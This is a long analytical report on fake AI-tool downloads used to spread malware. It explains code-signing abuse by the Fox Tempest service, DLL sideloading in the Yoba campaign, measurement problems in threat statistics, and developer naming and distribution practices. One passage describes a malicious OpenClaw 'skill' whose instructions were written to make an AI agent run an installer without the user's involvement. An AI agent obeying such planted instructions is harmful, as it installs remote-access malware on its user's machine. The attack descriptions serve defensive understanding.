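Windows and macOS have relied for years on the idea that people are safer if somebody checks who published a program before it runs, and Google's new rules for Android developers extend that idea. On a computer, the check depends on *code signing*, in which the publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to the program. Criminals who distribute fake AI tools have found ways to benefit from signatures without breaking the cryptography.

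### From the identity check to the first launch

To sign a program, a publisher first creates two linked keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one that anyone may see. The publisher sends the public key to a *certificate authority*, an organisation that operating system makers trust to check identities. The authority asks for evidence such as company registration records or, for an individual, an identity document. If the evidence is good enough, the authority issues a *certificate*, a small file that links the publisher's name to the public key. Publishers can also pay for an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, which involves stricter checks.

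Next, the publisher's software calculates a *hash* of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. It uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, and attaches the signature and the certificate to the program. Anyone can use the public key to test whether the signature fits the file, but only someone with the private key could have made the signature. Most publishers add a timestamp from an independent service as evidence that they signed while their certificate was valid, so Windows can keep accepting the signature long after the certificate has expired.

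When somebody opens a downloaded program, Windows calculates the hash again and compares it with the signed one. It also checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate and has not revoked it (cancelled it early). SmartScreen, a Windows feature, then checks the program's reputation, which depends partly on whether other people have already downloaded the same file, or other files from the same publisher, without trouble. New software can therefore set off a warning even if its signature is valid. If the program requests administrator rights, Windows asks the user to approve and shows the publisher's name from the certificate.

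Apple issues the certificates for Mac software itself. Developers who distribute a program outside the App Store sign it and then upload it to Apple for *notarization*, an automated scan for malware and signing mistakes. Programs that pass get a ticket, which the Mac looks for when the user first opens the program. Apple can cancel the ticket if the program turns out to be malicious. An App Store reviewer might judge whether a program does what its maker promises, but nobody at Apple does this for notarization.

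A valid signature shows whose certificate the signer used and that nobody has altered the file since. The signer may still be dishonest, and the name on the certificate is only as reliable as the certificate authority's identity check. A signature also normally covers a single program file, so if a downloaded archive holds a signed installer and five other files, the installer's signature is no evidence that the other five are safe.

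### Malware with its own certificate

The most direct way to exploit this trust is to get a certificate in somebody else's name and sign malware with it. Criminals have traded certificates for more than a decade, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), but now they no longer have to do the signing themselves. A group Microsoft calls Fox Tempest, which had begun selling its service by May 2025, let customers upload a malicious file to a website and get it back signed.

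Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) explains that the group got its certificates from Microsoft's own Artifact Signing, a cloud service that lets developers sign their programs after passing an identity check. Fox Tempest set up hundreds of accounts and subscriptions on Microsoft's cloud and created more than a thousand certificates. Microsoft thinks the group very likely passed the check with stolen identities from the United States and Canada, and its other account of the case also mentions fabricated ones. The difference matters for any remedy, because a careful check of records can expose an invented company but will often approve someone using a real person's stolen documents.

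Customers ordered through an online form in English and Russian, choosing a plan for $5,000, $7,500 or $9,000. Those who paid more moved up the queue. Microsoft says that another criminal service, which rented out computers, cost as little as $24 a month. Criminals are unlikely to pay hundreds of times as much for signatures that make no difference.

Microsoft says a signature can be worth the price because signed files look more trustworthy to Windows and the user, and because security products tend to detect them less often in the first hours or days of a campaign. The "Awesome AI Windows Plugin" carried one of Fox Tempest's signatures. If the people behind the plugin paid the top price and used the signature only for that one run against more than 66,000 devices, it cost them about 14 cents per device.

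Each of these certificates was valid for only 72 hours, which limits how long someone can sign new files but not how long the signed files can circulate. Microsoft lists two of the group's certificates that it first saw on 18 and 21 March 2026 and last saw on 11 May, more than seven weeks later. The list doesn't show whether Windows still accepted the signatures by then.

Most of the attacks Microsoft describes had nothing to do with AI. In its main example, a ransomware group called Vanilla Tempest had Fox Tempest sign fake installers for Microsoft Teams. The group bought ads that sent people searching for Teams to counterfeit download pages. The installer put a program on the victim's computer that gave the attackers remote access, and in some cases they then deployed ransomware, which locks files so that attackers can demand payment. Attackers could use the same signing service and kind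 of ad to spread a fake installer for an AI product.

Signed software can also be malicious without imitating a known brand. RH-ISAC, an association through which retail and hospitality companies share security information, describes a campaign that Trend Micro named EvilAI in its report *EvilAI Malware Impersonating AI Tools*. The operators distributed signed productivity programs with AI features, such as PDF editors. The programs appeared to work, but also collected browser data and prepared the computer for other malware. A user who checked the signature and tried the program would have found nothing wrong.

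### How Microsoft disrupted Fox Tempest

Microsoft revoked more than a thousand certificates that it attributed to Fox Tempest and closed the fraudulent accounts it found. The group adapted in February 2026 by giving customers access to ready-made virtual machines on a hosting company's servers, where they could upload their files and receive signed copies.

On 19 May 2026 Microsoft unsealed a lawsuit in a federal court in New York that also named Vanilla Tempest as a co-conspirator. It seized Fox Tempest's website, took hundreds of the group's virtual machines offline and blocked access to a site that held its code. Microsoft reported that criminals were complaining about trouble using the service, and it saw Fox Tempest trying to move its operations and customers to another signing service. Microsoft says it has since strengthened its identity checks and is working with other signing services.

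Microsoft published these results on the day it announced the lawsuit, so they can't show whether the disruption lasted. The company is also describing its own failure, since it ran the service that approved the false identities and makes the operating system that trusted the resulting certificates. Neither of its reports on Fox Tempest gives the number of files the group signed or of fraudulent applications Microsoft rejected, so it is hard to tell how much stricter checks will help.

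Users can sometimes spot a fraudulent certificate by checking the publisher's name. The certificate normally names the person or company whose identity the criminals used, so a fake Teams installer would show a publisher other than Microsoft. But users have to know what name to expect, which is easy enough for Microsoft and much harder for a small AI company whose legal name differs from its product's.

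### Genuine installers with a malicious library

The fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads on GitHub that Check Point Research reported in October 2026 would have passed even that test, because the signed program in each one came from OpenAI or Anthropic. By then, Check Point had followed the campaign for two months and named it Yoba. *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the operator set up repositories and web pages on GitHub for supposed desktop apps called GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus.

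People found these pages among Google's top results. Unlike many of the fakes on GitHub, the repositories showed no sign of purchased stars or forks. Check Point thinks the operator used search poisoning, choosing titles, descriptions and web addresses that would rank well. InternetUA's *Фейкові ChatGPT і Claude заражають ПК* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology news site, mentions Google's advertising results in its opening but also describes search poisoning when it explains the method.

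Each download was an archive containing the genuine signed program and a malicious *library*. A library is a file of ready-made functions, for tasks such as playing a sound, that several programs can share. Programs often load a library by name, without specifying its location. For many libraries, Windows then searches the program's own folder before the system folder that holds the real one.

In *DLL sideloading*, an attacker exploits this order by placing a malicious library (a DLL, in Windows terms) with the expected name beside a legitimate program. The program loads the malicious file instead of the real one and runs its code. In the Yoba archives, the malicious file had the name of a standard Windows multimedia library, and the installer loaded it automatically.

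This process doesn't alter the installer, so its signature stays valid. The malicious code runs inside a program that Windows has already identified as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, with whatever rights the user gives that program. A user who checks the publisher's name in the administrator prompt will see the correct one.

Check Point's Eli Smadja wrote that the research does not indicate that OpenAI or Anthropic was compromised. The attackers did not need to steal a signing key, since criminals can also download any signed installer that a company gives to the public.

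### What Yoba installed

The malicious library first checked the computer's keyboard layouts and went no further if it found Russian or one of several other languages from the former Soviet Union, not including Ukrainian. It also checked for signs of an analyst's test environment. Criminals often put a password on malicious archives to stop automated tools from opening them, but this operator did not. According to Check Point, the malware's defences against analysis already kept detection rates very low.

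Once it had administrator rights, the malware created a scheduled task that started three minutes after every restart under the Local System account, one of the most powerful accounts in Windows. The malware listed Microsoft as the task's author and labeled the task as part of Windows Media Player.

The task kept a loader on the computer. To find its next instructions, the loader downloaded the profile picture of a Telegram channel and used part of the image to work out a web address. It then looked up that address through an encrypted Google service and found a hidden link to a file on a public file-hosting site. The operator could switch to a new address by changing the picture, so blocking one address would do little good. To a company watching its network, this traffic looks much like an employee's ordinary use of Telegram and Google.

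The last file in the chain was usually XMRig, a program that uses a computer's processor to earn cryptocurrency. InternetUA reports that the program paused while the victim was using the computer, so the victim was less likely to notice a slowdown.

Secret mining uses the victim's electricity and wears out the machine, which is a much smaller loss than stolen passwords or an emptied wallet. But the operator could do worse, because the loader can download other programs and has the rights to do almost anything on the computer. InternetUA therefore advises people who ran the installer to disconnect from the internet, look for unfamiliar scheduled tasks and run a full antivirus scan.

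InternetUA calls the Yoba campaign large but gives no number of victims, and it includes no statement from OpenAI or Anthropic. The pages held top places in Google's results, which suggests that many people saw them, but it is unclear how many opened the archive.

### Borrowing somebody else's signed program

Criminals can also pair an AI lure with a signed program from an unrelated company. Zscaler describes a March 2026 attack that used a deceptive "skill", or add-on, for OpenClaw. Its installation instructions were meant to get an AI agent to run an installer without the user's involvement. The installer delivered a program for controlling the computer remotely, and the attackers abused a genuine, signed copy of the video-meeting program GoToMeeting in the process.

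Attackers sometimes combine sideloading with a certificate of their own. Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026), a malware analysis that the blog credits to an AI agent, examines an archive that posed as an advertising contract from an Indian exam-coaching academy. The file that victims opened was a genuine copy of Microsoft Word, which loaded a malicious library from the same folder. The library also had a valid signature, from a new EV certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice. The attackers had padded the library with 101 megabytes of random data, which put the archive over the size limit of some scanning services.

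This case had no AI theme, but it matters for designing defences. A security tool that accepted any file with a valid signature would have approved both Word and the library. A tool that checked whether the signer, a chiropractor, was likely to have written part of Word would have caught the library.

### What developers can change

The most direct remedy for Yoba is to build installers that load only trusted libraries. A developer can restrict the search to the Windows system folder, or have the program check that its own publisher signed the library. Windows loads the libraries a program needs to start before it runs any of the program's code, so the developer has to set the restriction when building the file. The versions of the OpenAI and Anthropic programs that Yoba's operator chose evidently did not block the malicious library.

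Apple already does something similar on the Mac. Notarized programs have to use a protected mode that, by default, lets them load only libraries signed by Apple or by the same developer. Developers can switch this restriction off, for example to let their program use other people's plug-ins.

A safer installer protects people only if criminals can't easily use an older one. Signed copies of earlier versions remain in circulation, and Windows will keep accepting them because of their timestamps. Criminals could also switch to another company's program, as the GoToMeeting case shows. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore keep their future installers from being used to deliver malware, but they can't make a fake Claude download harmless. A safer installer also wouldn't affect malware signed by Fox Tempest, which doesn't need any part of the genuine product.

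Store distribution addresses the problem of neighbouring files. Many apps in the Microsoft Store come in a package format whose signature covers everything inside, so an attacker can't add a library without breaking the signature. A criminal might still be able to take a signed program out of its package and use it on its own. The store also lets people find software without a search engine, and InternetUA recommends it along with Anthropic's own download page. Using the store would have protected the victims of Yoba and the people who downloaded fake Teams installers, but they went to Google or clicked an ad, and a store listing doesn't remove counterfeits from search results.

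Some developers publish a *checksum*, the hash of a genuine file, on their website so that users can compare it with the hash of what they downloaded. With a checksum, a user could have detected a fake Teams installer with a Fox Tempest signature, because its hash would differ from that of the genuine installer. With Yoba, the result would depend on which file the user checked. The archive would match nothing that OpenAI or Anthropic had published, but the installer inside it was genuine, so a user who unpacked the archive and checked the installer would have found a match and then run the malware. In either case, the user has to visit the real website to find the checksum and could download the program there instead.

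Regularly replacing signing keys and certificates, known as certificate rotation, limits the damage from a stolen key, but nobody stole a developer's key in the Fox Tempest or Yoba cases. Fox Tempest's certificates already expired after three days, and the group obtained more. Rotation would not have stopped Yoba either, because a new certificate doesn't cancel signatures made with the old one.

Revoking the old certificate could make Windows reject the installers that Yoba's operator borrowed, but other programs signed with it might also start to produce warnings or fail to run for honest users. Frequent rotation limits this disruption because each certificate covers fewer programs. A company that signed each release with a separate certificate could revoke the one for a vulnerable installer without affecting the rest, though it would have to provide a replacement first.

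## How many people are affected, and whether the AI theme adds harm

Criminals spend money on signing services, advertisements and hijacked accounts, so counterfeit AI software presumably earns enough to cover the expense. The number of victims is much harder to estimate, because most of the figures security companies publish are counts of files or alarms.

### What the main counts measure

The largest total for malicious files comes from Kaspersky, whose products detected more than 92,000 attacks disguised as AI services between January and early May 2026. Fake versions of ChatGPT made up 49% of them, and fake versions of Claude and Gemini made up 18% each. Kaspersky counts an attack each time its software flags a file on a customer's device, so one customer who tries to open the same file three times may count as three attacks. Since the total includes only files the software recognised,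 most of these customers probably came to no harm.

Kaspersky's *Inside the 2026 SMB threat landscape* (2026) reports that from January to April the company detected 33,352 attacks using the names of five AI services against small and medium-sized businesses, almost five times the figure for the same months of 2025. ChatGPT's name was on 42% of these, Claude's on 24% and DeepSeek's on 20%, according to Kaspersky's *Malware attacks on SMBs disguised as AI services surged by five times* (2026). The number of different files rose by only 21%, to just over 1,100. Most of the increase came from each file being detected more often, about 30 times on average compared with seven or eight a year earlier.

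ANY.RUN, another security firm, runs a sandbox, an isolated computer where people can open suspicious files and links to see what they do. The Hacker News' *Fake AI Attacks Spread Across US Companies* (2026) reports that the firm linked 1,258 public analyses between April and October 2026 to fake AI campaigns. People who submit a file usually suspect it already, and several people can submit the same one, so the total is not a count of victims. Despite the headline, US businesses made up only 16% of the targets that ANY.RUN could assign to a country, or at most about 200 if each analysis had one target.

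The numbers fall when people check each case. Sophos tagged 86 cases in its monitoring service as involving AI in the year to June 2026, and its staff confirmed that 34 were real attacks. In another 25, a harmless AI programming tool set off an alarm, and the remaining 27 only contained an AI keyword. Analysts found four more cases separately, which brings the total to 38, most of them impersonations.

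*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), a Unit 42 analysis, examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had turned up on customers' computers. The rest, about 97%, existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, and most of the collection consisted of experiments, security tests and researchers' submissions. The collection mixes brand impersonation with malware that AI helped to write, so we can't tell how many of the 12 were fake AI products. Still, a large number of samples doesn't necessarily mean a large number of attacks, which is a reason for caution about the 15,000 samples that Kaspersky found posing as AI agents.

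### From a detection to a loss

An invented example shows how far apart these measures can be. Suppose criminals buy ads for a fake Claude installer, with these results:

| What happens | People | Who could count them |
|---|---|---|
| They open the fake download page | 10,000 | The company hosting the page |
| They download the file | 500 | The company hosting the file |
| They never open it | 100 | Probably nobody |
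| Their security software blocks it | 300 | The maker of that software |
| The infostealer runs and sends out their data | 100 | The criminals |
| They lose money | 20 | The victims and their banks |
| They report the crime | 2 | The police |

If each of the 300 protected people tries to open the file twice, the security company records 600 attacks, none of which did damage. It may record nothing for the 100 people who were infected, because its software either missed the file or was not on their computers. A journalist could truthfully write that the campaign reached 10,000 people, that a security firm blocked 600 attacks, or that the police know of two victims.

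Nobody has published the full set of numbers for any of the real cases. Huntress counted the organisations infected through the fake Claude download page of July 2026, but not the people in them. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) says the fake DeepSeek V4 installer was unpacked on at least one confirmed victim's computer, but gives no total for downloads or infections.

An infection doesn't always lead to a loss. A *stealer log* is the package of data that an infostealer takes from one device, and criminals trade these logs in bulk. *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026) puts the number shared on underground platforms over the past five years at more than 110 million. With so many available, criminals probably never use a large share of them. Some victims lose money months later and don't connect the loss with a program they once opened.

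Counts of malicious files also miss people who lose money without downloading malware. Kaspersky found a website selling an AI service "built for contractors" that would supposedly handle estimates, invoices and schedules. People who pay on such sites usually receive nothing, but there may be no malicious file for a scanner to flag. For the same reason, the counts miss people who bought overpriced subscriptions to fake chatbots.

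The largest counts of people who installed something malicious come from browser extensions. The two copies of AITOPIA's chat sidebar together had over 900,000 users, nearly ten times Kaspersky's worldwide total of detections. As far as anyone knows, these users lost private conversations and browsing data, but no money.

### Why the vendors' totals disagree

Kaspersky's figure of 92,000 can't be close to a world total. A security company sees only the computers that run its products. Microsoft says that one run of the fake "Awesome AI Windows Plugin" targeted more than 66,000 devices in one day, over two-thirds of what Kaspersky detected worldwide in about four months. Microsoft probably sees many more home computers than Kaspersky does. Kaspersky was also looking for fakes of popular AI services and might not have counted a plugin with an invented name.

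A security company's customer base also affects which brand seems most dangerous. Claude's name was on 18% of Kaspersky's detections overall and 24% of those at small businesses, but Sophos found it in 26 of its 38 cases. Sophos drew its cases from businesses that pay for monitoring, whose staff are probably more likely than home users to want Anthropic's coding tool. ChatGPT is better known to the general public, which may be why it leads Kaspersky's list.

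Figures on where victims are have a similar problem. In the campaign that used shared Claude conversations, Trend Micro reports that 67.2% of the visits it counts as victims came from the Asia-Pacific region and 30.5% of the traffic came from Taiwan. It concludes that the criminals aimed their ads there. That may be true, but Trend Micro is based in Tokyo and may simply see more of what happens in Asia.

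Keyword matching can inflate totals as well as miss cases. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts in corporate security teams rose 685% between February and June 2026, but that 94.1% of them were noise and only 5.8% were genuine risks. Companies were adopting AI tools quickly then, and ordinary use of a new tool can set off alarms, as in the 25 harmless cases at Sophos. Publishing the 685% figure alone would give the impression of a wave of attacks.

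Kaspersky's totals also include *potentially unwanted applications*, its name for much the same nuisance software that Unit 42 calls grayware. Kaspersky's headline calls all 92,000 "malware attacks", although its first sentence includes the unwanted programs. *Fake ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini apps now used as bait for malware attacks* (Shivam, 2026) repeats the number as "malicious attacks" and doesn't mention the unwanted programs. Kaspersky has not published separate figures for malware and unwanted programs, so the share of real malware is unknown.

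Counts from different years may use different units. The headline of Dawn's *Nearly 8,500 small and medium businesses faced cyberattacks through mimic AI tools* (2025) refers to businesses, but the figure is the number of users at such businesses who encountered malicious or unwanted files. Those files imitated popular online productivity tools, not only AI products. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 2026 figure of 33,352, which counts detections and covers only five AI services. Kaspersky's own fivefold comparison uses attacks for both years.

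All these companies sell protection against the threat they are counting. Kaspersky's announcement ends with a list of its products, and The Hacker News' article promotes ANY.RUN's service to firms that handle security for others. This affects which numbers reach the headlines, though it doesn't make them false. In the same report on small businesses, Kaspersky counted 414,736 attacks disguised as messaging and video-call apps, more than 12 times the number disguised as AI services. The messaging and video-call figure had hardly changed in a year, and the press release was about the AI figure, which was smaller but had grown.

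McBroom is a partial exception, since security firms rarely announce that most of a threat is not reaching anyone. She also reports that her employer's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer, but that claim cannot cover samples the products did not detect.

### What official figures cover

Police have no reason to exaggerate the threat, but their statistics don't measure it. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers just over a million complaints, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Malware accounts for 893 of the complaints and $19.4 million of the losses, less than 0.1% of each. None of the report's crime types is specific to fake AI software.

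The report's "AI Related" label covers 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, but it doesn't measure the harm from fake AI products. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) explains that scammers use AI to make fake social media profiles, cloned voices and identity documents. A call from a cloned voice asking for money would qualify, but a fake ChatGPT installer may well not, because it is ordinary malware with an AI company's logo.

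The FBI's count of malware complaints must be far below the true number of infections. Ruellan's 110 million logs average about 22 million a year. If only one in a hundred came from the United States, that would be 220,000 a year, nearly 250 times the FBI's count. Some logs may be duplicates, but not enough to explain the difference. People report what they notice, such as a drained account or a stolen identity, and the FBI counts those complaints in separate categories. It received 67,456 complaints about personal data breaches and 31,675 about identity theft, and nobody knows how many began with a fake download.

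No police force or consumer agency appears to publish separate figures for losses from counterfeit AI software. No study seems to have asked people who installed such software what they were looking for, how they found it and what they would otherwise have done.

### New victims or new bait

The most important question for judging the harm is whether the AI theme adds victims. Someone who loses their passwords to a fake ChatGPT installer might otherwise have lost them to a fake video player, in which case the AI theme changed the bait without adding a victim.

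Whether AI lures more often add harm or just replace other lures depends on what limits the criminals. If they are short of money, accounts or malware, every AI lure uses resources they would have spent on another one, and total harm stays about the same. If they lack people willing to run an unfamiliar program, a popular new product gives them victims they could not otherwise have reached.

There is good evidence that criminals treat AI names as replaceable. The operation behind the fake DeepSeek V4 reused one loader under dozens of names, not all of them AI products, and Microsoft still sees older lures such as invoices working well. Criminals would therefore have had other bait if AI had never become popular. But AI lures have not driven out the old ones, so the evidence is consistent with the AI theme adding harm and with it adding none.

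The best evidence of which lures succeed comes from Ruellan, because every case in her data is a device that an infostealer infected. She studied 53,896 stealer logs that the monitoring company Flare observed between 7 June and 12 August 2025. Many logs include a screenshot taken at the moment of infection. She used a language model to work out from these what the victim thought they were downloading, and a second program to assign each case to a product.

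Ten names accounted for 34% of the infections, and none was an AI product. Grouped by kind, they were:

| Kind of lure | Infections |
|---|---|
| Five games: Grand Theft Auto, Roblox, Valorant, Counter-Strike and Fortnite | 7,398 |
| Microsoft software, including Windows and the KMS tools that activate it without payment | 6,419 |
| Internet Download Manager | 2,378 |
| Adobe software | 2,301 |

The least common of the ten was Fortnite, with 697 infections, or 1.3% of the total. Unless the program mislabelled a great many cases, no single AI brand can have caused more. AI products together could still have caused more, since the other two-thirds of the infections were spread over about 9,300 names. The program was also less reliable for rare names. The main weakness for our purpose is that the logs are from the summer of 2025, before OpenClaw, the fake Claude Code guides and the fivefold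 rise at small businesses. Criminals were already infecting huge numbers of people without using AI brands, but we can't use these logs to estimate how much AI lures have added since.

Kaspersky's more recent figures on small businesses are weak evidence that the AI theme adds harm. Detections of fake AI services rose by more than 25,000 in a year, while detections of fake messaging apps stayed about the same. If criminals had simply switched from messaging lures to AI ones, we would expect the messaging detections to fall. But a 6% fall would be enough to offset the whole increase, and Kaspersky says only that the change was marginal. The AI lures may also have replaced cracked software or game cheats, which the report doesn't cover.

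The case that the AI theme adds harm is strongest for programmers and office workers. A programmer following what looks like Anthropic's installation guide is trying to do their job and would be unlikely to download a cracked game on a work computer, so the usual lures might never have reached them. In a typical fake-installer case that Sophos saw, the victim had been searching for an AI coding tool. Someone who installs a game cheat, by contrast, knows the source is dubious and has often agreed to switch off their antivirus software first.

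Programmers are also more valuable targets for thieves. Shivam notes that a programmer's computer can give a thief source code, access to internal repositories, and the keys to cloud services and package registries. A coding agent on the same machine may have permission to change code and run commands. With the keys to a package registry, an attacker can put malicious code into software that thousands of other people install, as the Axios attackers did after compromising the lead maintainer's computer. Infecting one programmer can therefore cause more damage than infecting a hundred gamers, so a shift toward programmers can increase the harm even if the total number of infections stays the same.

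Criminals could already reach programmers by imitating tools unrelated to AI, such as Homebrew and Node.js. But more people probably install such tools now, and new ones probably appear more often.

From these cases, I think AI lures mostly replace other bait for home users, who come across them on film sites or while looking for something free, but add victims among people who install AI tools for work. No one has measured either effect.

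Ruellan's method could test whether the AI theme adds harm. The same analysis of logs from 2026 would show what share of real infections began with an AI product, and could show whether total infections rise after a big launch or only the theme of the lures changes. In the 2025 data, campaigns that imitated software collected over 60% of their infections within ten days, so any such rise should be visible in the daily totals. The logs also list files on each infected computer, so a researcher could check whether victims of AI lures are more likely to be programmers than victims of game-cheat lures.

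## Whether developers' release practices change their users' exposure

Developers choose an AI product's name, who may use it, where people can get it and how they install it. Security researchers have linked each of these choices to particular scams. They usually describe one case at a time, so they can show how a choice helped a counterfeit but not how many people would have been safe if the developer had chosen differently.

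### Names that change in public

OpenClaw, an AI agent that changed its name twice in a week, is the best example for the argument that developers' naming choices expose users to fakes. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, says its first name, Clawd, dates from November 2025 and was a pun on "Claude". Most people knew it as Clawdbot. Anthropic's lawyers asked Steinberger to reconsider the name, and on 27 January 2026 the program became Moltbot, a name he and the project's users had picked in a group chat at five in the morning.

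The project had accounts on GitHub and X. Renaming an account on either site can free the old username for anyone else to take. Malwarebytes' *Clawdbot’s rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* (2026) reports that people watching the change took the old names within seconds. The security firm Tenable reports that cryptocurrency scammers then used the accounts to promote a fake coin called $CLAWD. The coin reached a market value of $16 million, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, and Steinberger had to tell people that it was a scam. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, so buyers probably lost much less than $16 million.

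Malwarebytes also found a polished website that posed as the project's own. It named Steinberger as its author, advertised the real project's 61,500 GitHub stars, warned visitors about fake coins, and mixed genuine links with links to a copied repository. The copied code contained nothing malicious, but Malwarebytes thinks the operators were preparing a later malicious update that would have exposed users' AI accounts and chat apps. No such update had appeared when the firm published its prediction. Tenable describes more immediate harm by other attackers, whose fake "Clawdbot Agent" extensions for a popular code editor installed malware that gave them remote access.

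The second name change came two or three days after the first. According to Lyall's *Goodbye Moltbot*, Anthropic did not ask for it. This time Steinberger checked for conflicting trademarks, asked OpenAI whether it objected to "OpenClaw", bought web addresses and wrote code to move existing users across. No report of the second change mentions a lost username, so the preparation seems to have prevented that problem.

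OpenClaw's release practices did not keep counterfeits away. Domain buyers reacted within hours, and fake installers were on GitHub three days later. In March somebody sold an OpenClaw address ending in .org, so the project had apparently not bought every obvious variant. In February the new owner of AI.com, which had cost $70 million, was promoting his site as an easy version of OpenClaw. Willison (2026), a programmer and widely read blogger, thought it looked like vaporware because visitors could only reserve a username. OpenClaw is open source, so other people may build services on its code, and a user can't assume that an unfamiliar site offering it is a fraud.

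The renaming probably matters less than OpenClaw's sudden fame. The project drew two million visitors in one week, and criminals would have wanted to imitate it under any name. Keeping the first name, "Clawd", would also have been risky, because it sounds like "Claude" and criminals already use misspellings of Claude. Renaming does cause part of the problem, but developers can reduce that part at little expense. Malwarebytes advises them to register likely lookalike web addresses before they announce a new name, and to plan the change of usernames carefully.

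Version names confuse people in another way. Microsoft's list of fake installers includes two named after the "Pro" and "Thinking" versions of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 runs on OpenAI's computers and can't be installed. Users install the ChatGPT app, which keeps the same name when the model behind it changes. A download named after one of OpenAI's or Anthropic's commercial models is therefore almost certainly fake, but few people outside the field know the difference between a model and an app. Downloads named after DeepSeek V4 or Google's Gemma can be real, because their developers let people download the models.

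### What trademark and domain law can do

A trademark lets a company stop others from using its name on similar products if buyers connect the name with one company. The US Patent and Trademark Office fully registers a name that merely describes a product only if the applicant shows that the public now makes this connection. It refuses generic names, such as "Bread" for bread, altogether.

OpenAI has run into both rules. Gerben Law's *“GPT” Too Generic for Trademark Protection, Says USPTO* reports that the office refused in May 2025 to register "GPT" (short for "generative pre-trained transformer"). The office found that the software industry uses the term for a type of model and called it "likely generic". OpenAI had submitted a survey showing that software developers linked the letters with the company, but the office pointed out that ChatGPT's users include the general public.

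In March 2026 the US trademark office's appeal board ruled that "ChatGPT" merely describes a chatbot built on GPT technology, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. OpenAI can still register the full name, because the office had already accepted that the public connects it with the company. But other developers will probably still be free to use "GPT" in their products' names, and users can't tell from those letters who made an app.

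OpenAI had opposed more than 60 other trademark applications by mid-May 2025, including ones for ChefGPT, PetGPT and BloombergGPT. Most of the applicants were probably honest businesses, since people who spread infostealers don't apply for trademarks. The rulings therefore make little difference to malware, but they matter more for overpriced chatbots in app stores, where a reviewer has to decide whether a name contains somebody else's brand.

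Trademarks also affect who can recover a web address. Trademark owners usually file a complaint under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), which every buyer of a .com address accepts. The complainant must show that the address is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. Outside panels decide the cases. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency that administers many of these cases, earlier decisions do not strictly bind the panels. A successful complainant can have the address cancelled or transferred but receives no money.

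Someone outside OpenAI registered chatgpt.com on 13 December 2022, two weeks after the chatbot's launch, according to a report republished by the domain seller NiceNIC. OpenAI had not yet applied to trademark the name. The report dates its application to 27 December, while the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman gives 22 December. Using a name can create trademark rights before the trademark is registered, but it is harder to prove bad faith against someone who bought a descriptive name when the product was two weeks old. OpenAI filed a complaint the following year and now uses the address.

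Developers with invented names do better in disputes over lookalike addresses. DomainGang's *WhatsApp.ai* reports that a panel ordered that address transferred to WhatsApp, whose name is not descriptive. But Raheja's *Descriptive AI-Branded Mark on Supplemental Register Dooms Complaint* describes a company that lost its complaint in 2026. Its AI-themed name was on the trademark office's secondary list, for descriptive names that have not yet earned full protection. Developers who want to be able to act against such addresses therefore have a reason to choose a distinctive name and apply for the trademark before launch.

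Even a strong trademark has limited use here. A UDRP case normally takes about two months, but criminals may need an address for only a few days. The UDRP covers registered domain names, not usernames on GitHub, pages on Google Sites or the free prefixes that a domain's owner can add. Unit 42 found spammers who put "chatgpt" in the prefixes of five unrelated domains and advertised the links in blog comments that promised passive income.

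### Limits on access

When a developer announces a product that many people can't get, scammers can offer them a counterfeit. People may lack access because the product is invitation-only, too expensive or blocked in their region, or because the developer has withdrawn it after they started using it.

The best evidence comes from regional blocks. The operators of the ChatGPT proxy sites for Chinese users kept registering web addresses for months and charged for access that OpenAI did not offer in China. Better information about where the service was available would not have helped their customers, who already knew they could not use it, but similar information might have helped people who came across copies of OpenAI's video app Sora before the real app reached their country.

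Anthropic limits Claude Code to paying customers in supported countries. In other countries, the genuine installation command downloads a web page instead of the installer, and the computer tries to run the page as a program and reports a confusing syntax error. Anthropic explains this in the troubleshooting notes of its beginners' guide, but someone who doesn't find the explanation may well search for another installer, and counterfeits appear in search results. A plain message that Claude Code is not available in the user's country would remove that reason to search.

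The evidence on prices is harder to interpret. Criminals have offered free copies of paid Anthropic products, so there must be some demand for them. But criminals also imitate free products, including Google's Bard, the DeepSeek V4 model and OpenAI's Privacy Filter, so dropping a price may only change what criminals promise.

Withdrawal has the weakest support, because BforeAI identified no victim of the addresses that people registered after Claude Fable 5 went offline.

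Developers often have good reasons for these limits, such as the cost of running a model, local law or, for Fable 5, a government order, so it would be unreasonable to expect them to open every product to everyone just because criminals exploit the limits. They can state on the product's main page where it is available and which versions do not exist. That would help people who check, but not people who knowingly look for an unofficial free copy.

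### Missing and additional channels

DeepSeek published V4 on Hugging Face but did not create a GitHub repository for it. Microsoft says this increased people's exposure to a fake V4 repository. DeepSeek had a GitHub repository for an earlier model, V2, so people who had followed the company's releases had a reason to look for V4 there.

An official repository would probably have outranked the fake in some of the searches Microsoft ran. Because DeepSeek's account was established, its repository would have had a good chance of ranking first on GitHub for "DeepSeek V4", and on Bing and Google for the model's files. It might not have appeared in the two GitHub searches for an installer, where the fake was the only result, because DeepSeek did not make an installer. In a few minutes, DeepSeek could have set up a nearly empty repository that addressed both kinds of search by linking to Hugging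 Face and stating that no installer existed. Microsoft does not mention any response from DeepSeek.

Microsoft did not compare V4 with a model that had an official repository, and other cases suggest that having one is not enough to protect users. OpenClaw's genuine repository had over 100,000 stars when Bing's AI answer sent a Huntress customer to the fake "openclaw-installer". Criminals also published fake GitHub repositories for DeepSeek TUI, a coding tool that had a genuine one.

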